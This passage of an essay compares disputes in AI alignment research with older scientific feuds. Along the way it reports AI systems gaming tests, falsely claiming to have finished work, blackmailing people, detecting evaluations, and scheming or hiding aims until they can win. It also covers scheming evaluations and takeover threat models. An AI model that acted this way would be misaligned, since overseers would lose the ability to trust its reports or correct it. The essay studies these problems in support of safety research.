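O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask for the probability of extinction, because a single number conceals how unsure researchers are and how much their views vary. They have a point about medians, which can hide a split between camps. A panel in which half the members say 1 per cent and half say 40 can have nearly the same median as one in which everybody says 20.

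The *Expert Survey* (2025) on AI reliability and security is the closest thing to a survey by research programme. Researchers in industry, academia and civil society rated 105 areas of technical research for importance and for how much progress seemed possible. The survey was meant to guide funders, but ratings like these could also show whether, for example, researchers who look inside models have a low opinion of those who test them from outside, and whether that opinion depends on who employs them.

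### Opponents who write together

Some opponents have managed to write a text together. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. The same month Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project then criticized six of the essay's claims in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, but also thanked Narayanan and Kapoor for debating its members. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground was hard to find.

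That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, drafted a statement of what they shared, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement. Both sides think that alignment is unsolved, that current AI should not control critical systems and that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous.

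Each side also conceded something. Kokotajlo's group accepted that AI will be a fairly normal technology until it can do virtually everything people can. They had pushed back their median dates for that point from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if such AI arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. This concession changes little in their position, because they don't expect such AI that soon. They still think people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, and that other safeguards can make up for imperfect alignment. Kokotajlo's group expects those safeguards to fail once AI is much more capable than people.

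Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same trouble in 2021, and so did the forecasters in 2023. When theories differ mainly about the distant future, their supporters can disagree for years without ignoring any evidence, which is easy to mistake for entrenchment. The joint text proposes to try to get around this problem with measurements that would show early which future is coming. Its co-authors planned to keep working on these together.

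Kokotajlo also took part in an "anti-debate" with Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy. According to Liv Boeree's *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy*, they first debated whether governments should regulate advanced AI, then had to make the best case for each other's views and criticise their own. Such events show that some opponents are still listening, but people who agree to them are probably better listeners than most. The events also don't pair someone from one of Tegmark's camps with someone from the other. A joint text by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Nate Soares of MIRI on whether Anthropic should stop would be better evidence about the present feud.

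### What nobody has counted

Some people have changed sides, as Bengio, Coxon and Zarkesh did. All three moved towards the companies' critics, but that may only be because people who move in that direction are more likely to announce it. A critic who takes a job at Anthropic has little reason to publish an open letter about it. Counting moves in both directions would be tedious but feasible, because researchers list their employers on their papers. Someone could follow a few hundred alignment researchers from 2020 onwards and see whether moves between companies and their critics have become rarer.

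The next step would be to measure how often camps of alignment researchers cite each other. Önder and Terviö's method for economics would suit this because it finds the groups by computer, without a list of keywords. The data would have to include blog posts and company reports. The camps would be hardening if the strongest division grew from year to year and followed opinions about strategy more closely than research topics.

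Public concessions and criticism of one's own side are harder to count, because software can easily confuse a real concession with a polite phrase. Two readers could classify a sample of posts from each year, as Lamers and colleagues' readers did with citing sentences. In a yearly survey, alignment researchers could summarise the case against their own strategy and their opponents could grade the summaries, with results reported by employer and research programme.

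An experiment could measure distrust more directly than any of these. Researchers would read a short report of a safety test and rate how much they believed it. Everyone would see the same methods and results, but the report would name either Anthropic or one of its critics as the source, chosen at random. Some difference in trust would be reasonable, since companies have an interest in good results. But if critics trusted Anthropic's reports less each year, and Anthropic's staff trusted the critics' reports less each year, while the quality of the reports stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that the camps had hardened.

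## Which features of past feuds apply to alignment research?

Older feuds can help us judge how the quarrel in AI safety is likely to end, which we could not tell just from knowing whether the camps have hardened. By Hesse's rule, they help only where alignment research shares the features that shaped their outcomes. Alignment research shares several of those features, but it also has some that none of the six older fields had.

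### The charge of unfalsifiability

Drexler and Smalley argued about a machine that nobody had built, and string theorists can't build an accelerator powerful enough to find a string. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the pessimists in AI safety also make claims that can't be tested. They are not neutral, since they founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs, and their essay opens by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares think that present training methods will give AIs preferences very different from ours, and that once such AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

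Barnett and colleagues asked what the theory predicts about systems weaker than superintelligence, since asking for evidence about superintelligence itself would be unreasonable. They called a theory of training that predicts nothing about weaker systems "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares had listed some evidence from existing models, including blackmail by a Claude model and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answered that these are human vices, not alien ones. They also objected that Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behaviour in their book because companies train chatbots to sound friendly. By that reasoning, they wrote, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. Like some critics of string theory, they compared their opponents' method to theology.

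In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answered the essay passage by passage. S.K. saw an alien drive in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it on Reddit. S.K. also pointed out that no known model could seize power or survive without people. A model that can't win has little reason to rebel, so we can learn little from the absence of rebellions. S.K. added that even if AIs do have human drives, aligning them might be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism.

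Other defenders of the pessimists say that a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to its rivals. If optimists and pessimists expect the same behaviour from every system short of superintelligence, neither theory is easier to test than the other. The pessimists did make a risky prediction when they disagreed with people who thought human-level AI would not arrive in their lifetimes.

The charge is partly right. The cookie comparison is unfair, because we have long experience of colleagues and none of superintelligence. But if blackmail by a model supports the pessimists' theory, good behaviour has to count against it, just as the missing supersymmetric particles count a little against string theory. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that today's models would mostly behave well if the pessimists are right, and a 95 per cent chance if the optimists are. Someone who thought the two theories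 equally likely should, on seeing well-behaved models, lower the probability of the pessimists' theory from 50 to about 46 per cent. So the theory is not strictly unfalsifiable, but present models test it only weakly, which is an equally good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain either way.

### Tests on working models

Alignment researchers can at least experiment on the models they have. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, described results from such experiments in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). In his team's tests, an AI agent places a model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model grades what happened. By this measure, the Claude models from September and November 2025 behaved much better than those from May, and fairly simple extra training had nearly eliminated one worrying kind of misbehaviour.

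Results like these have changed some minds. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether an AI could ever learn human values. Training on vast amounts of human writing seems to have answered at least part of that question. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that began as an internal Anthropic document, argued that pessimists before 2020 had wrongly expected any AI to behave like a ruthless optimiser.

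Ryan Greenblatt came to a different conclusion about current models. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he wrote that they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, especially on large tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the companies' own figures. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of samples. Leike and Greenblatt could both be right, because a model can refuse to harm anyone and still lie about its work. They disagree partly about which kind of behaviour the word "misaligned" should cover.

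Experiments also settle less when nobody has agreed what the results would mean. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its makers don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. The researchers collected such anecdotes without working out how often apt combinations would turn up by chance. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and funding for the whole field collapsed after he published.

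Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one study, a model gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told it to, which may show only that models follow instructions. They suggest repeating tests of conflicting instructions with a harmless cover story. If a model also wavers when given contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend, its wavering over whether to shut down is less sinister. They say they want better experiments because the risk deserves to be taken seriously. The accidents of summer 2026 partly answer their complaint about contrived scenarios, since nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to role-play as intruders when they broke into Hugging Face. But an accident has no control group, so researchers can still argue about what caused it.

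The comparison with string theory therefore holds for only part of alignment research. Researchers can test claims about present models, and the results have shifted views in both camps, but they can't yet test whether the same methods will work on a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. Leike wrote that his field was still working "on easy mode", because researchers could read and understand what their models did. Physicists may never get the accelerator they need. Alignment researchers may get their superhuman system within a few years, but they are fighting over whether anyone should build it.

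### Jobs, money and access

According to Smolin, string theorists controlled so many jobs that few people were in a position to develop alternatives. Public funding for nanotechnology left out Drexler's programme altogether. In alignment research, a few companies employ many of the researchers and own the most capable models. Leike's team found and removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 better at detecting when someone was testing it. An outsider who suspected the same problem could not have searched the training data for its cause.

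Greenblatt noticed that people who work at AI companies are especially likely to think current models are well aligned. They may know more about the models, they may have joined because they already thought so, or they may find it uncomfortable to think otherwise. Summerfield and colleagues accuse the other side of groupthink, saying that a small, close-knit group of people who expect superintelligence soon wrote most of the papers on scheming.

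In alignment research, unlike in string theory, the dissenters have money too. Bengio's LawZero can hire someone who leaves Anthropic, whereas a young physicist who gave up on strings in 2006 had few places to go. One approach is therefore less likely to leave the others without money or researchers. A schism may also be more likely, though, if each side has enough money to hire only people who agree with it.

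### Policymakers in the audience

Macroeconomists and nanotechnologists argued in front of people who could act on what they said. Solow worried that the central bank would follow Lucas and Sargent, and Smalley worried that his field would lose public support because of fear of tiny robots. Legislators, regulators and investors are also listening to alignment researchers.

Claims tend to lose their qualifications before they reach such an audience. Summerfield and colleagues cite a widely repeated story that GPT-4 had hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retold it often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had operated the browser for the model. Collins would expect this outside the core set, where people hear the result without the doubts.

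Governments can also end a dispute without resolving the scientific question, as they did in nanotechnology. A ban on superintelligence, or a decision to subsidise it, would end much of the argument over strategy but would not show how hard alignment is. Policy does sometimes produce evidence, though. When the US Federal Reserve brought inflation down in the early 1980s, both schools of macroeconomics had trouble explaining some of the results. Laws that make companies report accidents could produce similarly useful evidence about AI.

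### Forums in place of journals

In alignment research, the research and the feud may both take place on the same forum. String theorists and their critics, by contrast, feuded on blogs but published their physics elsewhere. The geologists had to face each other at the Geological Society, and macroeconomists at the NBER. Weldon and Bateson had the British Association, but it met only once a year, and the biometricians founded their own journal.

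Summerfield and colleagues found that much of the work on scheming appears in blog posts and social media threads. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they discussed had been through formal peer review. They praised the field for releasing its data and code, and noted that many researchers state their doubts clearly. Apollo Research, for instance, warned in a blog post that its analysis was less rigorous than a published paper, but other people can still cite the post as firm evidence.

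Forums are fast and make replies hard to ignore. Barnett and colleagues published their essay on their company's website. Someone else posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers argued about it at length, and S.K. copied it onto LessWrong with objections between the paragraphs. No journal would have printed S.K.'s reply in that form. But someone who posts a first draft on a forum has to back down in public, while a geologist could try out a theory at the Society and drop it before anything reached print.

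*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes rules for the whole field, such as announcing a study's methods in advance and keeping claims in proportion to the evidence. It turns ideas from a series of essays by the researcher Nora Ammann into enforceable norms, which Ammann had deliberately not done. Shared standards are one of Longino's four conditions for useful criticism, so the proposal seems worth trying. But journals can enforce their rules by rejecting papers, which doesn't work for research that a company posts on its own blog.

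### A deadline, and mistakes nobody can correct

The geologists took about eight years to settle their feud, the geneticists took nearly twenty, and macroeconomists took roughly twenty to agree on a common kind of model. Physicists have argued about string theory for forty years. Kokotajlo's group expects AI to match people at virtually everything between about 2030 and 2035. If that is right, alignment researchers would have to agree about as fast as the geologists did, on a question that is harder to check than the one about rocks in Devon. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades longer to reach that level, which would make agreement less urgent and leave time for even a slow reconciliation.

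A mistake could also be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that methods developed on AIs too weak to resist have to work the first time on one strong enough to win. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between the two. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and argue that AIs will pass through a similar middle range in which people can notice problems and correct them. Companies made language models more controllable this way, by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Garriga-Alonso likewise expects many chances to fail, because progress has been smooth and new models are too expensive for one to leap far ahead.

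A gradual rise would help, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. However slowly AI improves, at some point people will rely for the first time on a system that could defeat them. A system that behaved well only until it was sure of winning would pass every earlier test. Whether training produces such systems is a factual question, and researchers may learn something about it from weaker models.

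Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute don't think doom is nearly certain, but they share this worry about feedback. Errors are tolerable in most sciences because later work exposes them. In alignment, an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They add that many tests may provide less evidence than they seem to. Suppose ten tests each have a 30 per cent chance of passing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that the model passes all ten is about 1 in 170,000. If they share a flaw, such as the model being able to detect that it is being tested, the chance could be close to 30 per cent.

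Alignment researchers have a reason to want rival schools, because people who distrust each other's assumptions are less likely to make the same mistake. A reader of Leike's essay worried that automated research would remove this protection. If copies of one model do most of the work, they may all share the same errors of judgement, with no independent group to notice them.

The disputants in alignment research also work for competing companies. De la Beche had a salary to protect, and string theorists competed for posts, but none of them worked for a company racing to sell what they were arguing about. An alignment researcher's result can delay an employer's product or damage the reputation of a rival's. Geologists on both sides could send fossils to the same London specialists, but a company that shares its best evidence about a model may also show its competitors how to build one.

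### Apollo or Kuhn?

Some people think comparisons with older sciences are fundamentally mistaken. The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa argues that his colleagues have focused too much on Kuhn and too little on complex engineering projects such as the Apollo programme. He thinks physicists without a shared framework may disagree about what progress means, whereas people in AI safety share the goal of building a superintelligence that is good for humanity and mostly disagree about how to do it. He also doubts that Kuhn's ideas have much support beyond Kuhn's own examples. He expects theories of AI agents to be messy, like biology, so that much of the work will remain even after researchers understand one another.

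The Apollo program also had a feud, over how to land on the moon. In 1961 the engineer John Houbolt went over his superiors' heads to argue that NASA should send a small lander from a larger craft in lunar orbit. NASA adopted the plan in 1962, but that September President Kennedy's science adviser was still disputing it with the rocket designer Wernher von Braun in front of Kennedy and reporters. NASA had the authority to go ahead anyway, and the lander worked in 1969. Nobody has that authority over alignment research, so if the disputants can't agree, the company that moves first decides for everyone.

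People in AI safety may also agree less about goals than Kwa thinks. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that no single goal unites everything researchers call alignment, because work that helps with one goal can set back another. For example, a model that always obeys its developer is less likely to take power for itself, but more useful to a developer who wants to take power. These disagreements are also partly factual. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give low priority to preventing one mostly do so because they find it implausible.

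In Kuhn's examples, a school won people over by solving a problem its rivals considered important, as Franklin did with the Leyden jar. An alignment researcher could therefore ask opponents which result would impress them and try to produce it, instead of explaining the same assumptions to them again.

Each comparison fits part of the field. Leike's team measures a fault, changes the training and measures again, which looks like engineering. Arguments about how a far more capable system would behave look more like the study of light before Newton. Kwa thinks Kuhn's view fits interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, better than alignment as a whole.

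### Does science correct itself?

If rival theories predict different results, experiments should eventually show which ones are wrong. For instance, classical physics could not explain how hot objects glow, and physicists turned to quantum mechanics. Some people infer that alignment researchers can keep working and let the evidence settle their disagreements.

Critics of this view in the effective altruism movement reply that the rival theories are about systems nobody has built yet. An engineer whose bridge stands up doesn't have to examine every assumption behind it, but an alignment researcher can't safely test a theory by building the system. They want researchers to state their assumptions, have others challenge them and hold conferences on the foundations of each approach, but they aren't asking everyone to adopt the same one.

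One objection to this plan is that only experienced researchers could do it well, and they may have better uses for their time. It also matters how much researchers can learn about strong systems by studying weak ones. If they can learn a lot, alignment is close to an ordinary science and experiments will settle most disputes. The closer current systems come to human abilities, the more surprising it would be if what researchers learn from them suddenly stopped applying to stronger systems.

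The older feuds give little reason to expect disagreements to resolve quickly on their own. Bowkis and colleagues mention the ether, which most nineteenth-century physicists believed in. Michelson and Morley's experiment found no sign of it in 1887, but Einstein's theory, which made it unnecessary, came eighteen years later. Few people took up Yule's attempt to reconcile Mendel with the biometricians until Fisher's proof sixteen years later. When rivals made faster progress, someone had usually arranged it. Fischer founded a conference, and the consciousness researchers spent nine months negotiating over predictions. Such efforts can help people act on evidence sooner, though they can't replace it.

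### Open conflict or restraint

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues for restraint. It distinguishes conflict, in which both sides may still be looking for a solution that suits them, from enmity, in which they have stopped looking. Telling groups they are enemies can help make them enemies, because groups that expect to have to destroy each other are more likely to try. The example it gives is a post on X in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. One reader thought Yudkowsky was addressing political leaders in general. Either way, he was encouraging people who command armies to think of AI companies as enemies.

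Several readers defended frankness. One pointed out that one side may already regard the other as an enemy, and that the other side loses by not noticing. Another gave the example of Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who head Anthropic and OpenAI. Many plans for governing AI assume that the two can cooperate. If they can't stand each other, people who politely avoid the subject let the planners make a mistake. Others argued that if you think a company may kill everyone but won't call it an enemy, nobody will believe you are worried.

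Keeping concerns private also has drawbacks. In 2025 Leike became nervous enough about deception in new models to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic. Outsiders learned of the memo from him in January 2026, when he also said that it had not aged well. If it had been right, people outside the company would have missed a warning. He now thinks it was too pessimistic, so publishing it might have caused needless alarm, but it would also have let outsiders check his reasoning and see why he changed his mind.

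Hostility can also backfire. One reader said that calling AI researchers evil drives away the people whose minds most need changing. Another distinguished between saying that someone is doing a dangerous thing and saying that they are the kind of person who does such things, which gives them no reason to stop, whereas they can respond to the first charge by stopping. O'Connor and Weatherall's model also suggests that hostility can backfire, because people who distrust a source learn less from its evidence.

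A researcher can usually publish the facts that others need, such as test results, accidents and broken promises, and leave out guesses about motives. Doing so addresses much of the case for both openness and restraint. This is harder with Amodei and Altman, because others may need to know about the hostility itself.

### The cases side by side

In the three fields where rivals largely came to agree, geology, genetics and macroeconomics, both sides could examine plenty of relevant evidence. In the other three, no experiment has tested the central claims. Alignment research falls between these two groups. Shared venues seem to matter less, since string theorists and their critics used the same archive and never agreed, while the geneticists reached an answer despite having rival journals. The six cases are not a random sample, so they can't show which feature matters most.

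| Field | Could evidence settle it? | Jobs and money | Interest from policymakers | Where rivals argued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String theory | Not with existing machines | One dominant school | Mostly research funders | Shared archive, popular books, blogs | Feud faded; question open after 40 years |
| Macroeconomics | Partly; plenty of data, but causes hard to separate | Rival universities, central banks | High | Journals, NBER conference | Largely converged over decades |
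| Geology | Yes; anyone could visit the rocks | Mostly self-funded gentlemen | Low | Geological Society | New shared view in about 8 years |
| Genetics | Yes, once mathematics linked the two kinds of data | Few posts | Growing, through eugenics | Nature, rival journals, yearly meetings | Combined theory after nearly 20 years |
| Nanotechnology | Not without new tools | Public programme that excluded one side | High | Magazines, open letters | One side excluded; question untested |
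| Consciousness | Partly; tests reached predictions, not core ideas | Private foundations | Low | Joint experiments, conferences, open letters | Still rivals, still working together |
| Alignment research | Partly; present models, but not far more capable ones | Competing companies, a few donors and governments | High | Forums, company blogs, some conferences | Undecided |
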